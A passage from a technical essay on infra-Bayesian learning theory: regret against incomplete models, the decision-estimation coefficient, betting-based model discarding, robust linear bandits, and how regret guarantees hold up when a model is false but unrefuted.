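V_M = max over actions a of min { E_μ[r] : μ in M(a) }

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent's regret against M over T rounds is

Regret(M, T) = max { T × V_M − E_θ[r₁ + … + r_T] : θ ⊨ M }.

The formula already assumes that M is true, because the maximum covers only environments consistent with M.

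Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, and a model gives the left one a probability of at least 0.4 of paying 1 and the right one a probability of at least 0.3. The worst-case value is 0.4, so an agent that always presses the left button has no regret in any environment consistent with the model, even one where the left button pays 40% of the time and the right one 90%. In that environment, the agent loses 0.5 per round against the more common benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight. Under Appel and Kosoy's formula, the agent's choice counts as a mistake only if the agent's class of models also contains a more precise true model, such as "the right button pays with probability at least 0.8".

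The weaker benchmark has the advantage that an agent can often meet it. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when an agent plays episodes of H steps against opponents whose actions it can't see, any useful bound on its regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with H.

In a simple example, the agent enters H digits, each 0 or 1, in each episode and then receives a reward. The model specifies only that this reward is between 0 and 1. In fact, the reward is 1 when the agent enters a fixed secret code and 0 otherwise. The best policy in hindsight enters the code every time and gets 1 per episode. But the agent can only find the code by trying one after another, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average when H = 20. The agent still has no regret against the model, because the model also allows a reward of 0 in every episode and so its worst-case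 value is 0.

Tian and colleagues therefore compare their agent with the worst-case value of the game, and prove a regret bound of order K^(2/3) after K episodes. Appel and Kosoy improve this to √K, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Ignoring constants, the two bounds after a million episodes are 10,000 and 1,000. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) reaches √K for a benchmark stronger than the worst-case value, again against arbitrary opponents. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the weaker notion of regret as a trade-off for assuming less about the environment.

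### The decision-estimation coefficient

An agent that always takes the action with the best forecast may never find out that another action is better. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well an agent can avoid this problem. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced it for complete models, as the value of a game between a learner who picks a distribution over actions and an opponent who picks the model. If the coefficient is small, the learner either has little regret in a round or gains information. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the relevant coefficient is the one for the convex hull of the models when nature can change its behaviour from round to round.

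Appel and Kosoy adapt the coefficient to incomplete models. Suppose the agent has a forecast for each action and draws its action from a distribution p. Let R(p) be its expected reward according to the forecast, and let D²_M(p) be the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the model M, averaged over the agent's actions. The coefficient for this forecast is

min over p of max over w of { Σ w_M (V_M − R(p)) : Σ w_M D²_M(p) ≤ ε² },

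where the sums run over the models, and the weights w_M are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. The agent looks for a p such that no model close to the forecast has a worst-case value far above R(p). The weights soften the cutoff. A model with an average squared distance of 2ε² still counts, but with a weight of at most one half.

The agent from the earlier example earns 1 if pressing a button turns on a light and 0.3 for waiting. Its list contains the empty model, with a worst-case value of 0.3, and an optimistic model, in which pressing works with probability at least 0.7. The current forecast probability that pressing works is 0.2.

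According to the forecast, waiting is better. But if the agent only waits, the optimistic model agrees perfectly with the forecast about everything the agent does, and the agent might be missing 0.4 per round. If it presses with probability q, the optimistic model has an average squared distance of 0.136q. The maximum over the weights is then

0.1q + 0.4 × ε²/(0.136q),

provided that q is large enough for the fraction to be at most 1. The first term is the cost of pressing, which the forecast puts at 0.1 each time. The second is the value the agent might be missing, multiplied by the largest weight the optimistic model can have. The best q is about 5.4ε, which gives a coefficient of about 1.09ε.

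### Estimations to Decisions, line by line

The algorithm that uses this coefficient is Estimations to Decisions, which Appel and Kosoy also adapt from the theory of complete models. It needs the number of rounds T, a failure probability δ and an error budget β. With the Robust Universal Estimator and |H| models, the budget is β = ln(2|H|/δ). The algorithm sets ε = √(β/T), puts all the models on a list, and repeats five steps:

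1. The estimator announces a forecast for every action.
2. The agent finds the distribution p that attains the minimum in the coefficient, using only the models still on the list.
3. The agent draws an action from p and takes it.
4. The agent observes the outcome, and the estimator updates the bettors' wealth.
5. The agent adds D²_M(p) to each model's running total, and discards every model whose total exceeds β.

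For every model M in the original class, Appel and Kosoy prove that

Regret(M, T) ≤ 2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ.

Here dec_ε is the largest coefficient for any forecast. The optimism term α bounds the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate the agent's rewards. The last term covers the chance that the true model's error exceeds its budget and the chance that the overestimate exceeds α. Each has probability at most δ, and in either case the agent could lose up to 1 per round.

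With 100 models, δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the numbers are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget β | ln(2 × 100/0.01) | 9.9 |
| ε | √(β/T) | 0.0315 |
| Optimism term α | √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))) | 470 |
| Failure term | 2Tδ | 200 |

The remaining term depends on the models. Suppose the agent with the button has discarded 98 of its 100 models, leaving the optimistic one and the empty one. When the forecast is 0.2, it presses with probability 0.17 and the coefficient is 0.034. If no forecast gave a larger coefficient for the full class, the first term of the bound would be about 683 and the whole bound about 1,350, or 0.135 per round.

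The failure term grows in proportion to T unless δ shrinks as T grows. With δ = 0.01, it would be 20,000 over a million rounds. Setting δ = 1/T cuts it to 2 and raises the error budget only to about 19.

How fast regret grows then depends mainly on how fast the coefficient falls with ε. If it falls in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If it falls only as √ε, the bound is of order T^(3/4). Appel and Kosoy also prove that if the coefficient falls more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret within order T^c for any c < 1.

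### The two steps that need a true model

The proof splits the regret in each round into two parts:

V_M − actual expected reward = [V_M − R(p)] + [R(p) − actual expected reward].

The optimism term takes care of the second bracket. For the first, write D² for the model's average squared distance from the forecast in that round. If D² is at most ε², the model can have weight 1 in the coefficient, so the bracket is at most dec_ε. If D² is larger, the model can have weight ε²/D², so the bracket is at most dec_ε × D²/ε². In both cases,

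V_M − R(p) ≤ dec_ε × (1 + D²/ε²).

The sum over all rounds is at most dec_ε × (T + ΣD²/ε²). Because ε² = β/T, this is at most 2T × dec_ε if ΣD² stays within the budget β.

The proof first uses membership to show that ΣD² stays within the budget. This is the estimator's error bound, and it holds only for true models because only their bettors are guaranteed favourable bets when the forecast is wrong.

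Membership also ensures that M is still on the list when the agent chooses p. If the agent had discarded M, it would choose p without regard to M, and the first bracket could be large in every later round. Suppose pressing the button really works with probability 0.7, but bad luck makes the agent discard the optimistic model. The agent may then wait forever and lose 0.4 per round. This happens with probability at most δ, because the agent discards a model only when the limit on ΣD² fails.

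### Discarding a model is a betting test

The rule for discarding models is a finite betting test as well as a comparison of distances. Let W be the factor by which the wealth of M's bettor has grown. The proof of the estimator's error bound shows that, if M is true, exp(ΣD²)/W is not expected to rise in any round. A Skeptic can therefore bet against M, on both the agent's random choice of action and the outcome, and have capital exactly equal to this ratio.

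With 100 models and δ = 0.01, the agent discards M when ΣD² exceeds ln 20,000, which means exp(ΣD²) is above 20,000. Since M's bettor started with 1/200 of the total wealth, W is at most 200, and Skeptic's capital is above 100. The agent therefore discards only models that Skeptic has already refuted at the threshold 1/δ = 100. By Ville's inequality, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever discarding a given true model.

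Skeptic can reach the threshold long before the agent discards the model. Suppose the button really works with probability 0.2, and hold the forecast at 0.2 for simplicity. The optimistic model's total error grows by 0.0232 per round, so the agent discards it after 427 rounds and about 73 presses. Skeptic's log capital grows by about 0.039 per round on average, so his capital reaches 100 after about 118 rounds.

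The agent could instead discard a model as soon as Skeptic's capital against it reaches 1/δ. The regret bound would still hold, because with probability at least 1 − δ, Skeptic's capital against a true model never reaches 1/δ. As long as the capital stays below 1/δ, the model stays on the list and ΣD² stays within the budget. This variant isn't in Appel and Kosoy's paper, but it follows from the same inequalities.

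### The pessimistic bettor needs no true model

With a complete hypothesis, an accurate forecast can't overestimate rewards by much, but a forecast that agrees with an incomplete model can. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true model implies that an action earns at least 0.7, the action actually earns 0.8, and the forecast stays at 0.9. The forecast agrees perfectly with the model, so the model's bettor never bets, even though the forecast is 0.1 too high in every round.

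Forecasting from past averages can cause the same problem. If an action pays 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0 in each of the next 5,000, a forecaster who announces the average so far overestimates the rewards by about 3,470 in total.

The pessimistic bettor makes such forecasts impossible to sustain. In each round it multiplies its wealth by

1 + η × (forecast reward − actual reward), where η = √(ln 2/T).

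The bet is fair at the market's prices, and it wins whenever the reward is below the forecast. With T = 10,000, η is about 0.0083. If the forecast is 0.9 and the reward is always 0.8, the bettor's wealth doubles in about 833 rounds. The bettor started with almost half of all the money, so its wealth can't grow any further after that, and the market must lower its forecast.

The limit on total optimism comes from the same calculation. Let x be the forecast reward minus the actual reward in a round. The bettor's wealth can at most double, and ln(1 + ηx) is at least ηx − η²x² because η is at most 1/2. Therefore

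ln 2 ≥ η Σx − η²T, and so Σx ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT = 2√(T ln 2).

For 10,000 rounds this is about 167. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who sees the forecasts. No model on the list has to be true, because the pessimistic bettor doesn't represent a model and bets only on the rewards.

The other 303 in the optimism term of 470 allows for chance differences between the rewards the agent received, which determine the bettor's winnings, and their expected values, which the proof needs. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits these differences, again in any environment. Since regret is itself an expected value, they average out, and the allowance is unnecessary. Without it, the optimism and failure terms together fall from 670 to about 267, because only the error budget can still fail. Appel and Kosoy's proof keeps the allowance.

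### A learner that averages over blocks

Some learners rely on a true model without using a betting market. Kosoy's 2024 thesis introduced a setting now called robust bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of many options, or arms, and each outcome can come from any distribution in that arm's credal set. In one example, an algorithm sets the timing of a city's traffic lights every day. The expected total number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown to the algorithm, and residents can divide these trips between the beach and the cinema differently every day, even in response to the lights. A small change in timing might change their behaviour abruptly, so the usual guarantees in hindsight, which need rewards to vary regularly with the arm, don't apply.

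Kosoy and Pathak study linear models of this kind. Under a hypothesis, the mean outcome m of an arm x satisfies certain linear equations whose coefficients the learner doesn't know. In the traffic example, one equation would set the expected beach trips plus the expected cinema trips equal to an unknown constant. The arms and outcomes are vectors in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. The equations hold exactly when the vector (1, x, m) lies in a certain linear subspace L.

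The simpler of their two learners keeps an ellipsoid E of vectors that it treats as close to L. It starts with a ball of radius 1/√n and then repeats three steps:

1. For each arm x, it considers the mean outcomes m for which (1, x, m) lies in E. If some arm has none, it picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward over these outcomes.
2. It plays the arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
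3. If the vector for this average is outside E, it enlarges E to include it.

We use membership to show that E stays close to L. If the hypothesis is true, the mean outcome given the history satisfies the equations in every round. The arm is the same throughout a block and the equations are linear, so the average of the block's n means satisfies them too. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the average of the observed outcomes is within about 1/√n of the average of the means. Every vector that enlarges E is therefore within about 1/√n of L, which keeps E close to L.

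Averages concentrate around the average of their means under any probability law. We need the model to be true only to show that the average of the means satisfies the equations. If the expected number of leisure trips changed with the seasons, a block's average would still be close to the mean for that block, but no single constant would fit all the blocks.

The remaining step is to count good and bad blocks. Since E is close to L, the learner's worst-case values are at most about 1/√n too low. Because rewards are linear, a block's average reward equals the reward at its average outcome. If that average outcome falls inside E, the reward is at least the worst-case value the learner computed for the arm, which was the highest of any arm. The learner therefore falls short by at most about 1/√n per round and doesn't need a pessimistic bettor. Over T rounds, these blocks add about T/√n to the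 regret.

A block whose average falls outside E can add up to a constant times n to the regret. But each such block increases the volume of E by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. The total regret is about n log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes it of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The improved learner can end a block as soon as the evidence is clear. It considers every possible outcome and adds a penalty that grows with the outcome's distance from the centre of E, relative to the size of E in that direction. It ends a block when this penalty, multiplied by the number of rounds so far, reaches a fixed limit. If λ is the strength of the penalty, each block adds about λ to the regret, whatever its length, and each round adds about another 1/λ. With about log T blocks, the total is λ log T + T/λ, and λ = √T gives a regret of order √T, again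 ignoring logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak prove that averages concentrate over every interval of rounds simultaneously, so the result also covers blocks whose lengths depend on the data.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, working from the authors' notes. No learner can have a better rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the problem and already require √T. Both learners run in polynomial time, but small changes to the problem, such as taking outcomes from a simplex instead of a ball, make it NP-hard.

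### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Experiments from May 2026 compared a small infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents. In one test, the first of two arms gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Some Bayesian agents chose the first, which guarantees only 0.3, but their priors put all the probability on one corner of the allowed range. With a uniform prior, they would also have chosen the second arm.

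In another test, the agents had to learn which of two arms paid 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated whether it was risky as Knightian uncertainty. The table gives results for the agents that always chose the action they valued most, with regret measured against the best policy for the actual world.

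| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and much better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution lost it a lot of reward. The figures imply runs of 100 rounds, in which it typically tried the higher-reward arm once and then avoided it. By Appel and Kosoy's formula, this behaviour has no regret in a safe world. This is because a model that specifies which arm gives more reward, but not whether it is risky, has a worst-case value of 0.3 per round, or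 30 in total, and the agent's expected reward was about 30.4.

The environments in both tests lay inside the infra-Bayesian agent's sets. The payment probabilities stayed within the stated intervals, and every world with a possible trap was one of the four combinations the agent considered. Even the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior gave the risky worlds a probability of 1%, so its hypotheses also included the truth.

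## Does the guarantee survive when a model is false but unrefuted?

Every Skeptic can fail to refute a false model if the model's squared distances from the truth have a finite sum, but the proofs of regret bounds assume that the model is true. An agent that relies on an unrefuted false model keeps every guarantee that holds with probability 1 in the long run. However, it can lose guarantees about a limited number of rounds, and it can lose everything through one irreversible step.

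### Guarantees that hold with probability 1

Take a round-by-round model M and a policy that achieves some long-run result with probability 1 in every environment consistent with M. The result could be an average reward of at least the worst-case value V_M. Suppose the true environment θ isn't consistent with M, but it never produces an outcome that M forbids, and the squared distances between θ and M have a finite sum. (If the agent picks its actions at random, each round's squared distance is an average over the actions.)

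Let θ′ be the environment that replaces each distribution in θ with the closest member of M's credal set. Since θ′ is consistent with M, the result fails in θ′ with probability 0. Because the sum is finite, the Kabanov–Liptser–Shiryaev criterion implies that the law of θ is absolutely continuous with respect to the law of θ′. The result therefore also fails in θ with probability 0.

Kosoy's 2017 convergence theorem is a guarantee of this form, so the forecasts converge to every true model on the list and to every false one that meets the conditions above. If the coin's bias at toss t is 0.6 + 0.1/t and the interval model [0.4, 0.6] is on the list, the forecasts for the next bit converge to the interval.

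A guarantee about a long-run average can hold even when the model is refuted. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each 0, and the coin has bias 0.6 + 0.1/√t. Skeptic refutes the interval model in the limit, but the agent's average reward still tends to 0.4, so the model's guarantee of 0.4 holds. Finer guarantees can fail. Let S be the sum of (reward − 0.4)/√t over the first T rounds, divided by ln T. Under every law in the interval model, S eventually stays above −0.05 as T grows, but for this coin it tends to −0.1.

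### Bounds for a fixed number of rounds

A bound on expected regret doesn't by itself imply a probability-one guarantee. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm depends on the number of rounds T, so it defines a different policy for each T rather than a single infinite run. Even one policy that runs forever can have low expected regret and still fail infinitely often. For example, an agent might work in epochs of 2, 4, 8, … rounds and, independently for each k, waste the whole kth epoch with probability 1/k. Its expected regret per round tends to 0. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent wastes infinitely many epochs with probability 1. Each wasted epoch contains more than half of all the rounds so far, so the average reward at its end is about V_M/2 or less.

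The proof of Appel and Kosoy's bound contains a stronger statement that avoids this problem. Outside failure events with total probability 2δ, the agent's shortfall stays below a fixed limit. Suppose we restart the algorithm in epochs of doubling length, with δ = 2⁻ᵏ in the kth epoch. The failure probabilities then add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many epochs fail. If the decision-estimation coefficient tends to 0 as ε does, the long-run average reward is then at least V_M. This guarantee does carry over to false models with a finite sum.

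There is also a version for a fixed number of rounds. Let L be the likelihood ratio of θ to θ′ after T rounds, and let λ be its expected value in the true environment. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every event A satisfies

P_θ(A) ≤ √(λ × P_θ′(A)).

For the coin with bias 0.6 + 0.1/t, λ is below 1.08 for every T. An event with probability 1 in 10,000 under θ′ therefore has a true probability of at most 1.04%.

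Appel and Kosoy's proof uses membership only to show that the forecasts' total error stays within a budget, and whether the error does so depends only on the history. If the error exceeds the budget with probability at most δ in θ′, it does so with probability at most √(λδ) in θ. The limit on optimism holds in any environment. The regret bound therefore still holds for the false model, with a failure term of T√(λδ) instead of Tδ. With 100 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/T², this term is about 1 for the drifting coin, but the smaller δ raises the error budget to 23.7, from 9.9 when δ = 0.01. Appel and Kosoy don't state this extension, but it follows from their proof and the inequality above.

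Research on corrupted bandits instead measures a finite error by the total amount an adversary changes the rewards, which is at most C. In a linear bandit, the expected reward before corruption is a linear function of the action, with an unknown parameter vector of dimension d. If rewards are 0 or 1, shifting the mean by c creates a squared distance of at most c, so a finite C implies a finite sum of squared distances. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) proves a regret bound of order √(dT log K) + dC for K actions, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the regret added by corruption doesn't grow with T. The adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the corruption, and no algorithm can then avoid added regret of order dC. If the adversary has to choose before seeing the action, random exploration averages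 out part of the corruption.

The cost also depends on how different the actions are. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose expected rewards differ by Δ. By changing the rewards by slightly less than Δ/2 per round, an adversary can force a regret of at least

(1/16) × min{√T, √(C/Δ)}

in one of two environments, provided that C ≥ 1/Δ and T ≥ 1/Δ². The same budget can thus do more damage when the actions are nearly equal.

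### One irreversible step

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 per round, or take a step that it can never undo. In every later round, the agent earns 1 if the step was safe and 0 otherwise. Under the model, the step is safe with probability at least 0.99. The true probability is 0.01, but the model is correct about everything else.

Under the model, stepping has an expected reward of at least 0.99 per round, so the agent steps. Its true expected reward is 0.01 per round, and with probability 99% it loses all reward.

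Skeptic can bet on this step only once. An allowed payoff S must satisfy

p·S(safe) + (1 − p)·S(unsafe) ≤ 1 for every p between 0.99 and 1.

At p = 1 this gives S(safe) ≤ 1, and at p = 0.99 it gives S(unsafe) ≤ 100. All later rewards are certain, so Skeptic has nothing else to bet on and its capital never exceeds 100. The model is therefore not refuted under the infinite form of the betting criterion. The squared distance is about 0.80 in the first round and 0 in every later round.

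The finite form with a threshold of 100 doesn't protect the agent either. A Skeptic who stakes everything on "unsafe" reaches the threshold with probability 99%, but only when the agent has already lost everything.

This example doesn't contradict the result for probability-one guarantees, because the model allowed a 1% chance of disaster and a finite sum preserves only probabilities of 0 and 1. Here λ is about 98, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows an event with probability 1% under the model to have a true probability of up to 99%, which is the true probability of disaster in this example.

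Discounting causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.7 for the first hundred rounds and 0.5 after that. An agent earns 1 whenever the coin lands 0, and gives each round 10% less weight than the one before. The interval model guarantees a weighted average of at least 0.4, but the agent gets about 0.3, because almost all the weight is on the rounds where the model is wrong.

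In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the credal set for an action is the same after every history, so an irreversible step has to happen within an episode, and the next episode starts afresh. If the model is wrong about that step in one episode, the agent loses at most that episode's reward. If the model is wrong in every episode, a Skeptic who knows the true probabilities multiplies their capital by about 90 per episode in the long run and soon refutes the model.

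*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the general difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an early choice can trap the agent in a bad state forever. According to the paper, earlier no-regret guarantees for such environments rely on restrictive assumptions, most commonly that the agent can make up for any error later. Some definitions of success compare the agent only with what is still possible after its past errors, so an agent in Hell does perfectly because all its actions now have the same result. Such a guarantee also holds after the failed step in the example, but it is worthless there.

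*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets the agent abstain instead. Although a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss, a cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. Worst-case reasoning can produce similar caution. If the credal set for the step allowed any probability of disaster, the agent would stay where it is. But whoever specifies the model has to make the set wide enough to include that possibility before the agent acts.

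### Errors about actions the agent never takes

A model can also be false in a way that never affects the agent. The earlier button model is false if the light would come on by itself after a hundred rounds of waiting, even if the agent never waits that long.

The guarantee still holds, which we can show by comparing the true environment θ with an environment θ′ that is identical except that the light stays off after a hundred rounds of waiting. θ′ is consistent with the model, so the regret bound covers it. The agent never reaches the histories where the two environments differ, so its distribution of histories and expected reward are the same in both, and the bound also holds in θ. For this proof, θ only has to agree with the model after histories that can occur, and for actions the agent might then take.

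The two environments produce the same history until the agent takes the problematic action. If the agent has a small probability u of taking it within T rounds, the expected total rewards in the two environments differ by at most uT, so the regret bound rises by at most uT.

An agent with a low regret bound must still, with substantial probability, test an action for which its model predicts a high reward. Suppose the left button pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the model puts the probability that the right button pays 1 at 0.8 or more, when the true probability is 0.2. In an environment where the right button pays 1 with probability 0.8, an agent that presses it at some point with probability u has a regret of at least 0.3T(1 − u). If the agent's regret bound is 1,350 over 10,000 rounds, u must be at least 55%. The agent behaves the same way in the true environment until it first presses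 the right button, so u is the same there.

A model that underestimates rewards doesn't break the guarantee, but it can still lead to poor results. If the model predicts a reward of 0.3 for waiting and the true reward is 0.9, an agent that never waits can meet the guarantee and still miss most of the available reward.

Appel and Kosoy use models that make fewer claims in their proof for robust Markov decision processes, where a credal set describes the next state and reward after each action. They replace each model with a surrogate that recommends one action in each state at each step. For this action, the surrogate requires only that

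E[f(next state) + reward] ≥ c,

where f gives each state a value between 0 and 1 and c is a constant. For all other actions it allows every distribution. If the original model is true, so is its surrogate, and low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the original.

A surrogate can also be true when the original is false. If pressing the button turns on the light with probability 0.7, the interval model is false because 0.7 is above its upper end. But if the agent earns 1 for the light, the claim "pressing earns at least 0.4" is true and gives the same worst-case value, so an agent with this claim on its list doesn't need the interval's upper end.

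Kosoy and Pathak similarly note that their learner for linear models may never learn the whole subspace that contains the possible mean outcomes. If nature always keeps to a smaller subspace, no observation can distinguish the two subspaces, but the learner doesn't need to learn the directions that nature never uses.

### Models that are slightly wrong in every round

If a coin lands 1 with probability 0.62, its flips refute the interval model [0.4, 0.6] in the long run. But an agent that earns 1 each time the coin lands 0 still averages 0.38 per round, only 0.02 less than the model guarantees. Refutation alone therefore doesn't show that a model is bad for the agent, just as going unrefuted didn't show that the model of the irreversible step was good.

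We can repair such a model by adding every distribution within Hellinger distance ε, as Appel and Kosoy do for infinite lists. The widened model M_ε is true if the true distribution is always within ε of the original model. With ε = 0.015, the interval [0.4, 0.6] widens to about [0.379, 0.621], which includes the coin's bias.

Widening the set lowers the guaranteed worst-case value. If two distributions are within Hellinger distance ε, the expected values of a reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most √2 × ε, so the worst-case value falls by at most this much. For ε = 0.015 the limit is 0.0212, and the worst-case value for the agent that earns 1 for each 0 falls by about 0.021, nearly the full limit.

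It also costs accuracy. The estimator's error bound applies to M_ε, and we can use Appel and Kosoy's triangle inequality for squared distances to compare the forecasts with the original model M:

Σ D²_M ≤ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) + 2Tε².

With 100 models, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.015, this is about 24 over 10,000 rounds and 470 over a million. The second term is 2ε² per round, rather than the 8ε² in their theorem for infinite lists, because here we widen each model itself instead of substituting a nearby one.

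Widened models are also harder to tell apart. By the same inequality, their decision-estimation coefficient at ε₀ is at most the original models' coefficient at √(2ε₀² + 2ε²). If the coefficient is proportional to its parameter, widening adds total regret of order εT.

This linear term also appears in misspecified linear bandits. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) defines the reward in this setting as a linear prediction plus noise and an unknown error of at most ε for every action in every round. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reports earlier regret bounds of order d√T + ε√d × T, along with a proof that a term of order εT is unavoidable. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ε√d × T exceeds d√T after 100,000 rounds. The 2025 paper avoids linear regret by assuming that each action's error is at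 most proportional to how much worse that action is than the best one.

Choosing ε is a problem in itself. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that an algorithm with a known limit on the misspecification can compensate by enlarging its confidence radius, which plays the same role as widening. Without a known limit, the algorithm does no better than one given no information about the problem's structure. An infra-Bayesian agent can hedge by listing each model at several widths. Ten widths per model add only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the error budget, although the larger class may have a larger coefficient.

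Appel and Kosoy object that approaches with a linear term usually require a good approximation everywhere, while realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. But a credal set can be wider in some regions than in others. A self-driving car could have narrow sets for dry roads and very wide ones for ice. Its guaranteed value would then fall only to the extent that its best policy depends on driving on ice.

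Chen and Rakhlin (2025), in *Decision Making in Changing Environments*, widen models by contamination. In each round, with probability β, an adversary can replace the observation with anything it likes. The set for a model M* then contains all mixtures

(1 − β)M* + βM′,

where M′ is arbitrary. If we apply this with β = 5% to every member of the interval [0.4, 0.6], we get [0.38, 0.62], which just includes the coin. Chen and Rakhlin say that other kinds of misspecification work in much the same way.

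The learner's loss has upper and lower bounds based on a version of the decision-estimation coefficient that ignores differences the contamination could explain. More data can't resolve those differences. For example, when the contamination level β is 5%, coins with biases 0.5 and 0.55 can produce identical observations. The results still need a membership assumption, called constraint realizability, which requires the learner's class to contain the set that actually limits the environment.

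### What if no useful model is true?

Widening helps only if some model in the class is close to the truth. In the discussion of Gelb's essay on credal sets and laws, a reader asked how anyone can justify probabilities over a list of laws if the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Kosoy replied that the class probably contains a non-trivial coarsening of the truth, which is a less detailed law that the truth satisfies. We can imagine starting with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but takes too much computation to use, then replacing each hypothesis with a tractable law that coarsens it, which gives a probability distribution over laws.

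Kosoy also suggested reading the prior as a set of weights on regret, so that the agent accepts more regret on complicated hypotheses. Because regret against a law is never negative, if the weighted average is at most 50, the regret against a law with weight 1% is at most 5,000.

In the same discussion, Pathak proposed using a credal set of priors over complete environments and requiring low expected regret under each prior. If the set contains every prior, this is ordinary worst-case regret, and if it contains only one, it is Bayesian regret. Another comment objected that this doesn't address unrealizability, because the true environment would still have to be one of the hypotheses. On this view, the imprecision has to be inside the hypotheses.

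Kosoy's reply seems plausible, since people often know reliable partial facts about systems they can't simulate. But the empty model is also a coarsening of the truth, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how much payoff the true models guarantee. Rare exceptions can greatly reduce that amount. Suppose pressing a button pays 1 with probability 0.9, except that it pays nothing after a complicated pattern in the history, which occurs at most once in each block of 1,000 rounds. If no model in the class can describe the pattern, the model "pressing pays with probability at least 0.9" is false. A true model that gives pressing the same credal set after every history must allow a probability of 0, so it guarantees no payoff from pressing.

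Describing time more coarsely recovers most of the value. If the agent treats each block of 1,000 rounds as a single round, the model "always pressing earns at least 899 per block in expectation" is true. This is an average of at least 0.899 per original round. However, the agent has a thousandth as many rounds to learn from, and a regret bound of order √T grows by a factor of about 32.

If every informative model is false, the agent can still rely on the empty model, provided it is on the list. The empty model's distance from any forecast is 0, so the agent never discards it and its regret bound always holds. When waiting gives a reward of 0.3, this bound guarantees the agent about 0.3 per round in the long run, as long as waiting remains possible.
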